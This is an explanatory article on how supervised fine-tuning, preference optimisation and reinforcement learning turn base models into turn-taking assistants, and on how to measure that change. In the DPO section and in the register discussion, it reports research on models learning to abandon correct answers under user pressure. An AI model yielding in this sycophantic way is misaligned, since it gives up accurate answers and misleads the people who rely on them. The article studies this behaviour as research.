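# How fine-tuning turns a base language model into a turn-taking assistant, and how to measure the change

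## Base models, assistants and the way each writes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers make one in two phases. Pretraining teaches the network to predict a vast collection of documents and produces a base model. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into an assistant model, the kind people use in ChatGPT or Claude. Both are the same network with somewhat different numbers inside it, but they write differently. A base model continues whatever text it receives, while an assistant model replies to the person who wrote the text, writes only its own side of the conversation, and then stops.

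### Next-token prediction

The pieces of text are tokens: whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, and a handful of special symbols that do not occur in ordinary writing. For a text of $T$ tokens, the model's probability for the whole is the product of its probabilities for each token given everything before it:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to give high probability to the tokens that came next in the documents. To generate text, a program picks a token from the network's distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the sequence, or until the text reaches the maximum length the model can handle, called its context window.

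This kind of prediction requires knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model must have learned multi-digit multiplication. But nothing in pretraining marks the text a model is given as a message addressed to it.

A base model treats the request "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" as the first line of a document, and its continuation depends on what sort of document begins that way. If the document is a page from a cookery forum, a recipe follows. If it is a list of sample requests, the most likely next line is another request. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives "Give me a recipe for cake" as an example of a continuation that fine-tuning should teach a model to avoid.

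Lambert shows the same behaviour in a large model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an online gambling law, a plant-breeding treaty and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained from that base, also names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

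Hewitt and colleagues put numbers on how much a base model already has. They took pairs of instructions with their proper responses and checked how often a model gave the right response a higher probability than a response that belonged to some other instruction:

$$p(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p(\text{response}' \mid \text{instruction})$$

In the ranking test, the base model Llama-2-7B passed on 80.4% of pairs and a fine-tuned version passed on 77.4%. For OLMo-7B-Feb2024, an early open model from Ai2, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. But when a judge model compared written replies, the two base models beat their fine-tuned counterparts only 2.4% and 4.7% of the time, respectively. This is probably because a base model is unlikely to write any proper response, whether to the right instruction or the wrong one, compared with all the continuations that aren't responses. The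 ranking test is also coarse, since telling a tiramisu recipe from a cover letter is much easier than telling a good recipe from a poor one.

### A conversation as the network receives it

A base model can act as an assistant without fine-tuning if the prompt provides the right context. Marks and colleagues describe a method from 2021 that placed fourteen helpful conversations before the user's question. After those conversations, a helpful reply is the most probable continuation of the text.

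Assistant models receive conversations through a chat template, a short piece of code that wraps each message in special tokens marking who is speaking and where the turn begins and ends. In Lambert's example, a system message tells the model to respond in the style of a pirate. System messages hold standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The user then asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The network receives all of this as one string: a start-of-turn marker, the word "system", the pirate instruction and an end-of-turn marker; then a start marker, the word "user", the question and an end marker; and finally a start marker and the word "assistant".

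The network continues from there. In the example it produces "Oh just 6." and then the end-of-turn token, the special token that ends an assistant's reply. The surrounding software stops generation when that token appears. If the user writes back "Are you sure about that?", the software appends the question to the string, which already contains the earlier reply, and opens another assistant turn. The network then predicts again.

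Much of the turn-taking happens outside the network. The template that Lambert prints, for example, raises an error if user and assistant messages don't alternate. The network only has to write text that suits the assistant's turn and give the end-of-turn token a high probability at a sensible point.

Different model families use different markers. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) tabulates the templates of five assistant models. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 put special tokens around a role name, Mistral puts the user's message between bracketed tags, and DeepSeek-7B-Chat uses the plain words "User" and "Assistant", each followed by a colon. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out a weakness of plain words, which is that a user may type "User:" in a legitimate question about delimiters. The role names seem to matter less than one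 might expect, since Hewitt and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they replaced them with the labels A and B before fine-tuning.

With the template in place, the assistant model still gives probabilities for the next token, as the base model did. The GRAPE paper says that "nothing about the model changes" in instruction tuning, except that it is now more strongly conditioned to complete a question with an answer. This describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fairly well, since that first stage of post-training only trains the network to predict the replies in example conversations. It fits the later stages less well. Preference optimisation favours the better of two replies, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program or fixed rule marks as correct, so the resulting probabilities no longer estimate how some existing body of text would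 continue. Marks and colleagues argue that even then the model is best understood as predicting what a character, the Assistant, would write next, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

### Register, style and disposition

In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad define a register as a variety of language associated with a particular situation of use, including its communicative purposes. To describe a register, they set out the situation, count the words and structures that are common in it, and explain why those features suit it. Friends walking to a restaurant often say "I" and "you" and ask many questions because they are together and interacting. Those features are rare in news reports because a reporter addresses nobody in particular and rarely has reason to mention her own life.

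In their account, registers differ in how often features occur, but hardly ever in whether they occur at all; news reports, for example, also contain pronouns. One reply containing "you" therefore proves very little, and a comparison needs many texts from each side. Their account also allows an analyst to define a register as broadly or as narrowly as the study requires, from academic prose in general down to the methods sections of medical papers. A researcher can therefore treat the reply to a user's message as a register of its own, the turn-taking register.

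Biber and Conrad use "style" for features that no situation calls for, such as those that reflect the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period. Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neurobiber*, use the word more loosely, for variation at the level of an individual, a group or a subject area, while *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) limits it to one person's language habits. For comparing models, the useful definition of style is narrow and covers only what can vary in how something is said without changing what is said or done. Lambert compares two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one first says that the situation sounds stressful, then also recommends practice and rest. But it adds advice to pick the one or two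 points the audience should remember, so even in an example written to illustrate style, the content changes slightly along with the tone.

A disposition is a stable tendency to choose or judge in a certain way across formats and situations. In the helicopter example, suppose the model answers correctly, the user asks whether it is sure, and the model withdraws the answer. If it does so only in chat, and only after that phrase, the cause may be a habit of the chat register, in which a challenge usually calls for an apology. If it also gives way when the doubt comes from a colleague in an email it is drafting, or from a note beside a multiple-choice question, then yielding to pressure looks like a disposition, whether the model yields bluntly or warmly.

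### The marks of the turn-taking register

The table lists five features of a reply that can be observed without looking inside the network, and compares each with what a base model might do with the tiramisu request.

| Mark | Assistant model | Base model, possible continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the other party | Speaks to the person who asked, often as "you" | Describes tiramisu to no one in particular |
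| Answers the last turn | Gives a recipe | Asks for a cake recipe |
| Keeps to one role | Leaves the next message to the user | Writes the next speaker's lines as well |
| Opens and closes in set ways | Begins with a stock phrase, ends by offering more help | Begins and ends as the document at hand would |
| Stops | Produces the end-of-turn token after the recipe | Runs on to other matters or to the length limit |

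Several of these changes appear early in training. Lambert's book comes with an exercise in which the reader fine-tunes the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model and prints its replies to the same prompts every 50 steps. At step 0 the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps it gives concise answers and ends them properly.

Researchers need to count these marks in different ways. Frequent use of "you" is a register feature in the strict sense, spread through the whole text, so researchers can measure it as a rate per thousand words. A set opening occurs once per reply and is more a matter of convention than function. Biber and Conrad would therefore class it as a genre feature, and researchers record it as present or absent. The stop is a single token that the user never sees.

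An assistant model can also write the user's turn when the template opens it, though with uneven success. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) had assistant models write the user's next message and checked whether it was a genuine follow-up to the assistant's reply. The gpt-oss models, OpenAI's open-weight family, responded most readily when the researchers cut the assistant's reply short or added a question to it. Qwen models tended to restate the original prompt whatever the reply had been. A test of whether a model keeps to its role therefore has to fix which role marker comes last in the string.

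### Many names, no common score

Researchers have studied this set of features under several names. Hewitt and colleagues call it instruction following, Marks and colleagues call it the Assistant persona, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) calls it a default persona. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* uses "interaction awareness" for one part of it, sensitivity to the other speaker. Corpus linguists such as Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, treat the difference between base and assistant models as register or stylistic variation.

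Studies that use different names also use different measures, and no single score is generally accepted. Hewitt and colleagues see a spectrum of better and worse responses with "no single boundary", so they measure how often a judge model prefers one model's replies to another's. Milička and colleagues place texts on dimensions built from counts of grammatical features. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) measure the distance between the feature counts of human and machine texts in five registers. They test only assistant models, because base models tend not to follow the test's instructions. The usual workaround is to have every model continue a piece of human writing, but they object that the sample already contains the register being tested.

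### Two model families with their stages on view

To see where in training each mark arises, a researcher needs stage checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each stage of post-training. Many developers release only the final model. For example, Qwen 3 32B, a close competitor of the open models described here, was released without its base model.

Ai2 has published two model families that fill the gap. *Tulu 3* (2024) starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and provides a checkpoint after SFT, another after direct preference optimisation (DPO, the form of preference optimisation most used in open models), and the final model after RLVR. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides its own base models, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Each base model has an Instruct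 version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first. Both versions go through the same three stages as Tulu 3.

The scores in Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT* illustrate why it is useful to measure each training stage separately. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the 32B Instruct model scores 74.4 after SFT, 86.6 after DPO and 93.4 after RLVR. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model rates chat replies with a correction for length, it scores 42.2, 69.7 and 59.8 after the same stages. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show a gain on both benchmarks but hide the drop on AlpacaEval 2 after RLVR.

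Other groups have begun to build on these releases. *WildTrace* (2026) started new training runs from Olmo 3's base, SFT and DPO models, using Ai2's own data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) took unintended habits that Tülu 3 had picked up during SFT and tracked them through the two later stages. Some grew stronger and some weaker, but they generally didn't disappear, and the researchers found no simple rule that predicted whether a habit would strengthen or weaken.

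Neither Olmo 3 nor Llama 3.1 has a base model known to have been trained without assistant-style text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining, a 100-billion-token stage before the base model is complete, to prepare the model for post-training. Olmo 3's base model may therefore show some signs of the turn-taking style before anyone fine-tunes it. Outsiders cannot check Llama 3.1 because Meta released the weights without the pretraining data. Hewitt and colleagues had the same doubt about Llama-2-7B, so they repeated their experiments on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, a weaker model whose developers had not intentionally included any instruction data, and reached similar conclusions.

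## How the three training stages teach a model to reply in turns

All three stages of post-training change the network in the same basic way. A program scores a piece of text, calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the score, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score. The stages differ in whose text they score and in what earns a good score. These differences determine which features of the turn-taking register each stage can teach.

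### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT keeps the task of pretraining, predicting the next token, and changes the documents. Each document is now a conversation in the chat template, and usually only the assistant's part counts towards the loss, the number that training reduces:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ now make up a conversation, and $\pi_\theta$ is the next-token probability given by the network with parameters $\theta$. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's turn and 0 for all others. The loss uses the natural logarithm, so a token with probability 1 adds nothing to it and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

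In the helicopter conversation, the mask is 0 on the pirate instruction, the question and the markers around them. It is 1 on "Oh just 6." and the end-of-turn token that follows. Suppose the network at first gives the end-of-turn token a probability of 0.01. Training raises this probability, perhaps to 0.9, where the token adds only about 0.1 to the loss. Since probabilities must sum to one, this leaves less for other continuations, such as a second joke, an unrelated paragraph or the user's next question. Training on this token therefore teaches the model to stop after its reply and not to write the user's next turn.

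The user's words never count towards this loss. They are in the context of every assistant token, however, so the model is trained to use them when predicting the reply. It learns to answer the last turn because the replies in the data do so. It isn't directly trained to write the user's turns, which may explain the uneven results in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, where assistant models had to write them. Masking is a setting in the training code, so anyone comparing models from different developers should check whether each developer used it.

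The code that computes the loss also determines how much the stop token counts. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) traced a gap in performance to a widely used software library that averaged the loss differently depending on how the training run split up its batches, and they switched to a plain sum, as in the formula above. If the code averages over all tokens together, each token has the same weight. If it averages within each reply first and then across replies, a token in a ten-token reply weighs a hundred times as much as one in a thousand-token reply, and the model learns about stopping mostly from short replies.

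Olmo 3 is first trained on the end-of-turn token during SFT. Ettinger and colleagues tried introducing it earlier, in small midtraining runs on chat data that included the special tokens, but the resulting base models produced those tokens in their answers. Their score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With the same template written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The team then removed both the template and the special tokens from the midtraining data.

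The remaining marks, such as set openings and closings, come from whoever wrote the replies, usually another assistant model. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues kept existing replies by humans and leading models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write most of the rest. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues replaced replies by older OpenAI models with new ones from GPT-4.1. Both teams filtered out replies that mentioned other developers, since these might have taught the model to introduce itself as another developer's product. Lambert and colleagues also wrote the replies to 24 fixed prompts by hand and included each ten times. Style is harder to filter out than names, and the way these models greet people and sign off probably comes in large part from OpenAI's models.

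### Direct preference optimisation

DPO starts from the SFT model and works on pairs of replies to the same prompt. It uses no separate model to score them. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen reply and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

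The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Each fraction divides the current model's probability for a whole reply by the reference model's probability for the same reply. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how far the model has to move from the reference to reduce the loss by a given amount.

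Before training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen reply, which makes it about seven times as probable as before, and −3 for the rejected reply, which makes it about one-twentieth as probable. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is $0.1\times(2-(-3))=0.5$, so $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62 and the loss is about 0.47. For a given $\beta$, the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss, even though the chosen reply has also become less probable.

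The log-ratio of a reply is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, and the preference label applies to the whole reply. If a judge prefers a reply because it gets a date right, and that reply also opens with a kind word, uses headings and ends by offering more help, training tends to make all of those features more likely, because the loss contains no information about which tokens led to the preference. In a single pair this is noise, but over 200,000 pairs training consistently reinforces whatever appears more often in the chosen replies than in the rejected ones. The effect is stronger for features the judge likes for their own sake, such as headings or warmth.

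Length is the best-documented case. Ettinger and colleagues found that the model judging their pairs tended to pick longer replies, and that large models write longer replies than small ones. In a fifth of the pairs from their judge, the chosen reply was more than about 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. For Olmo 3 Instruct, they therefore filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs so that the two replies differed by no more than 100 tokens. This lowered some maths benchmark scores, but the model with shorter, more direct replies almost always did better in the team's informal trials.

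In Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues put a correction in the loss itself by dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its reply. If the chosen reply in the example has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100, the log-ratios become +0.01 and −0.03 per token, and with their $\beta$ of 5 the margin is 0.2. In a comparison on an early checkpoint, the length-normalised version reached an average benchmark score of 57.3, against 55.7 before preference training and 55.2 with ordinary DPO. But they tried six settings of the normalised version, with scores from 46.8 upwards, and only one of ordinary DPO, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is better in general.

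The two families also build their pairs differently. For Tülu 3, four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating became the chosen reply, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. For much of the Olmo 3 data, a large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote every chosen reply and a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote every rejected reply, so no judge was needed.

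This second recipe, called delta learning, shows how much DPO depends on contrast. Ettinger and colleagues took a 7B reasoning model with an average score of 70.3 and continued SFT on the large model's replies, which lowered the score to 64.5. When they instead used the same replies as the chosen half of DPO pairs, the score rose to 72.9.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains what such pairs reward. If a large model $C$ writes all the chosen replies and a small model $R$ writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is $\log\,(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$, where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a reply $y$. Any habit more typical of the large model than the small one raises this reward, including habits nobody meant to teach. In the paper's experiments,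 the trained model picked up a tendency to abandon correct answers under pressure, although no pair openly showed it. SFT on the chosen replies alone passed on much less of this tendency.

When both replies in a pair end properly, DPO mostly makes the model stop earlier or later, because both replies contain the end-of-turn token but differ in how much text comes before it. Similarly, pairs in which neither reply writes the user's lines don't directly teach the model to stay in one role. To teach the model to answer the last turn, Olmo 3 Instruct has 10,000 multi-turn pairs in which only the final reply differs. In a model that already takes turns, DPO has the most room to change openings, closings, headings and tone.

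### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In SFT and DPO the replies exist before training starts. In RLVR the model writes its own, and a program checks them. Lambert and colleagues state the goal as

$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward $v(x,y)$ over replies $y$ that the current model writes to prompt $x$. In Tülu 3, the reward is 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second term measures how much the model's distribution over replies differs from that of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

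To improve the average, the training program has to know whether an answer did better than usual for its prompt. Tülu 3 uses an algorithm called PPO, in which a second network estimates the reward to expect. Olmo 3 builds on GRPO, which needs no second network because the model answers each prompt several times and the program compares the answers with one another. In standard GRPO the advantage of answer $i$ is

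$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group and std is their standard deviation. Take eight answers of which two are correct, with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each correct answer gets $0.75/0.433=+1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$.

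Ettinger and colleagues leave out the division, so in Olmo 3 the same answers get +0.75 and −0.25. Dividing gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions. With the division, a correct answer's advantage is 2.65 when it is the only correct one in eight, and 1 when half are correct. Without the division, the advantages are 0.875 and 0.5. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is 0, and the Olmo 3 code drops the group and fetches another.

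The advantages then enter the objective that Olmo 3 maximises:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the current parameters divided by the probability under the parameters before the update. The clip function keeps that ratio within limits set by $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, so that one batch cannot move the model too far. The full version also has a factor that corrects for small differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them, but it has no penalty for drift from the starting model.

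Every token in an answer carries the same advantage, so rewarding a correct sum also rewards the polite phrase before it. But the phrase gains nothing if wrong answers contain it just as often. If all eight answers open with the same words, the two correct ones add 0.75 each to the opening's total advantage and the six wrong ones subtract 0.25 each, which leaves zero. A correctness reward therefore has little direct effect on tone, address or closing offers unless they correlate with correctness.

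Format and length are different because they affect whether the program finds a correct answer. The GSM8K checker in Tülu 3 takes the last number in the reply, so a correct answer followed by another number can be marked wrong. Checkers for precise instructions test form directly, such as whether a reply has exactly three paragraphs. An answer that runs past the token limit usually gets no reward. Tülu 3 goes further and gives −10 to any reply without an end token. This penalty is as large as the reward for a correct answer, and it trains the model to end its reply regardless of the content.

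Because a correct reply can be written in many tones, tone can drift during this stage. When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on precise instructions like those in IFEval, IFEval scores rose but scores on AlpacaEval, the judged chat benchmark, fell. Their main runs mix in ordinary chat prompts, and with this mix AlpacaEval scores did not fall. Qwen3 32B scores each reply to the chat prompts between 0 and 1, with or without a reference answer, so the last stage of Olmo 3 is only partly RLVR in the strict sense, and a change in its chat style may come from the judge.

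### The two recipes side by side

The table shows the amount of data at each stage. SFT examples often repeat a prompt with different replies, so there are fewer distinct prompts than examples.

| Model | Starts from | SFT examples | Preference pairs | RL prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B base | 939,344 | 271,409 | 29,946 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | Olmo 3 7B base | 2,268,468 | 200,000 | 104,869 |
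| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Olmo 3 Think 7B after SFT | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | 171,950 |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero 7B, maths | Olmo 3 7B base | none | none | about 13,300 |

Think's SFT data is mostly reasoning. Maths problems from one collection make up a third of it, with up to sixteen worked solutions to the same problem. Only about 4% comes from WildChat and OpenAssistant, two collections of conversations between people and assistants, compared with 14% in Instruct and 11% in Tülu 3. The Think replies come from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which write out long deliberations before answering. The card for Ai2's *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO* includes a sample in which the model deliberates about a dinosaur and a cow named Moo Moo, names the cow the winner in one sentence, and ends with an end-of-text marker.

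Instruct starts from the Think model after SFT instead of the base model. In a test on an intermediate version, this raised the average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8. Ettinger and colleagues report no leftover deliberation in the replies and hardly any change in their length. It still complicates measuring the stages, because the step from Olmo 3's base model to the Instruct SFT checkpoint contains two rounds of SFT, and the first taught a rather different way of writing.

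The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made this design well known with R1-Zero in January 2025. Ai2 trained separate versions for maths, code, precise instructions and general chat, and one on a mixture. These models can help show how much of the assistant's register appears without SFT demonstrations. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used them in this way and found that the RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's variety, while Think and Instruct lost most of it.

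RL-Zero is an imperfect control, however. Its base model had already seen instruction data in midtraining. The chat and mixture versions also learn from a judge's scores, so the maths and code versions are better evidence about the effect of rewarding correctness alone. And because the base model had never trained on the chat template, simple plain-text prompts worked much better than the usual template, so RL-Zero and Instruct differ in prompt format as well as training. When Ettinger and colleagues gave out rewards at random, benchmark scores did not improve, so the gains from real rewards are unlikely to come from answers that the base model had memorised.

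Tülu 3 (2024) is now an older model, but it set the pattern. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how Ai2 adopted its practices for the OLMo 2 models, with RLVR as the final stage. By Olmo 3, the relative weight of the stages had changed considerably. For Tülu 3 8B, the final RL run took 65 hours on eight GPUs, or 520 GPU-hours, compared with 192 for SFT and 80 for DPO. RL raised the 8B model's average benchmark score from 64.7 to 65.1 and left the 70B model's average unchanged. In the 32B Olmo 3 Instruct model, RL raised the score on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, from 23.3 to 57.9. Findings about whether and how RLVR changes a model's register in Tülu 3 may therefore not carry over to models with much heavier RL.

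### Repeated and interleaved stages

The largest models are no longer typically trained with a single pass through SFT, DPO and RLVR. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes post-training as many rounds. In each round, the model writes new replies, a reward model or judge scores them, and the model is then trained with DPO or PPO, or trained to copy the best replies. DeepSeek R1 was trained with SFT on reasoning, then RL on reasoning, then SFT on the best of its own answers, and finally RL again. The second SFT stage used text from a model that RL had already changed, so habits learned from reward became part of the demonstrations.

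Recipes from 2026 add more steps. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi trained specialists from a shared SFT model, each with its own SFT and RL, and then merged them by on-policy distillation. In this method, a single student model writes answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialist teachers. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the other models that use it. He also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and RL grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026.

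For a model built this way, a comparison of the base with the final version cannot separate the effects of copying, comparison and reward.

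## Setting up a fair comparison between a base model and its assistant

The simplest comparison uses a matched pair, a base model and the assistant its developer made from it. Any difference between their weights (the numbers inside the network) comes from post-training. Many developers publish such pairs, so researchers can check whether a result holds across many of them. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs from 23 model families.

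Checkpoints from different training stages, when available, allow a finer comparison. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) tested OLMo 2 1B at four points in its training. The test used ten statements, such as "I am conscious", in five wordings, with 25 continuations sampled for each combination.

| Share of continuations | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks of itself as an AI | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
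| Says yes when asked directly ("Are you conscious?") | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |

A matched pair would give only the first and last columns. The middle columns show that self-description as an AI appeared at the SFT stage and that more than half of the fall in yes answers occurred at the DPO stage. But the base model received plain text while the other three received their chat template, so the jump at SFT could come from the training, the format, or both.

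### Prompting the base model

The obvious approach is to give both models the same plain text, which works well when the test doesn't require a written reply. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models the same short stories, each missing its last word, and measured the probabilities the models assigned to two possible endings. Plain text works less well for written replies, because a base model may not reply at all.

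Plain text is also an unfamiliar input for the assistant model. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time. Most answers made time a river or a weaver when the template was used, but without it they also made time a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. *LLM DNA* (2025) argues that leaving the template out is fairer, because doing so made a method for detecting related models 1 to 3% more accurate. But leaving it out may well help that method by hiding what post-training changed, which is what a study of register is meant to measure.

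One small addition to plain text is to put "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used little more than this, to avoid eliciting the reasoning under study. Small changes in framing still strongly affect a base model's output. In Šekrst's test, which used the same base model and the same ten statements throughout, the share of continuations that matched a pattern for denial ranged from 10.4% to 53.6% across the five wordings. A rate from one wording is therefore weak evidence about a base model, and a study should average over several wordings and report the spread.

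Worked examples give the base model more help. They show what an answer looks like and where it ends, and *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used them to get short factual answers from base models. But the base model also copies the examples' style, so it will probably use headings and bold type only if the sample answers do. Anyone measuring formatting should therefore run one set of formatted examples and one set of unformatted ones, and anyone measuring closing offers should keep such offers out of the examples. The assistant model should also receive the same examples in at least one condition, as it did in Huang and colleagues' study.

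Another method turns the request into an opening for the base model to complete. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) asked assistant models to describe something in a sentence and gave base models a line that began "If I had to describe" and ended "I would write the following". *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) likewise gave base models a statement to complete and assistant models a direct question. This method is reasonable for studying knowledge or choice of topic, because each model gets a task it can do. It is a poor choice for studying register, because a first-person opening makes "I" more likely in the text that follows.

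Finally, researchers can give the base model the assistant's chat template, which it has never trained on. Whether this works depends on the model family. Qwen 1.5 0.5B's base model handles the template without trouble, but Gemma 2 9B's mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until researchers changed the role labels slightly. Templates also differ within families. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) found that, of four model sizes, only the two larger ones have templates that open the assistant's turn with an empty reasoning section. The study gave each base model its assistant's template, so comparisons within a pair are fair, but differences between sizes may partly come from the templates.

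For the turn-taking register, it is probably best to start by giving both models the question-and-answer label in several wordings, with the full chat template as a second condition for both.

### Temperature, length and broken replies

Temperature $T$ controls how far sampling favours likely tokens. If the model gives token $i$ probability $p_i$, the program samples it with probability

$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

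Sampling at temperature $T=1$ uses the model's own distribution, and as $T$ approaches 0 the program always picks the most likely token. The same temperature affects two models differently. Suppose a base model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, while the assistant gives them 90% and 10%. At $T=0.5$, the less likely token still appears 31% of the time in the base model's text, but only about 1% of the time in the assistant's. Because post-training usually concentrates the distribution, a low temperature exaggerates how uniform the assistant's replies are. Sampling at $T=1$ avoids this, but the base model then produces more broken text.

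Always choosing the most likely token gives repeatable results, but each reply then depends on one token. Huang and colleagues used this method, then checked the result by sampling ten more answers at temperature 0.7 wherever an assistant model had been confidently wrong. In 68.4% of these cases, the model kept giving the same wrong answer. A second setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a given total. Šekrst fixed the temperature at 0.8 but left top-p at each model's default. Defaults can differ between a base model and its assistant, so a careful study sets both temperature and top-p.

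Differences in length can distort the comparison, because the assistant model stops and the base model often doesn't. Suppose every sentence from either model has a 1% chance of containing an apology. A five-sentence reply then has a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a thirty-sentence continuation has a 26% chance, even though the models are equally apologetic. Counting apologies per thousand words removes this effect, as does cutting both texts to the same number of tokens. But cutting also removes the endings of longer texts. Šekrst stored only the first 300 characters of each continuation, and seven in ten from the DPO and final models reached that limit, so any doubt expressed later went uncounted. Setting a generous limit and recording which replies ended on their own preserves the evidence about stopping.

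How much of the text gets scored can also affect the two models unequally. Šekrst's original labels were based only on first sentences. For the base model, they matched 80.4% of the labels from a later pass over the whole stored text, compared with about 92% for the three later checkpoints. Nearly all the changes were from unclassified to classified continuations.

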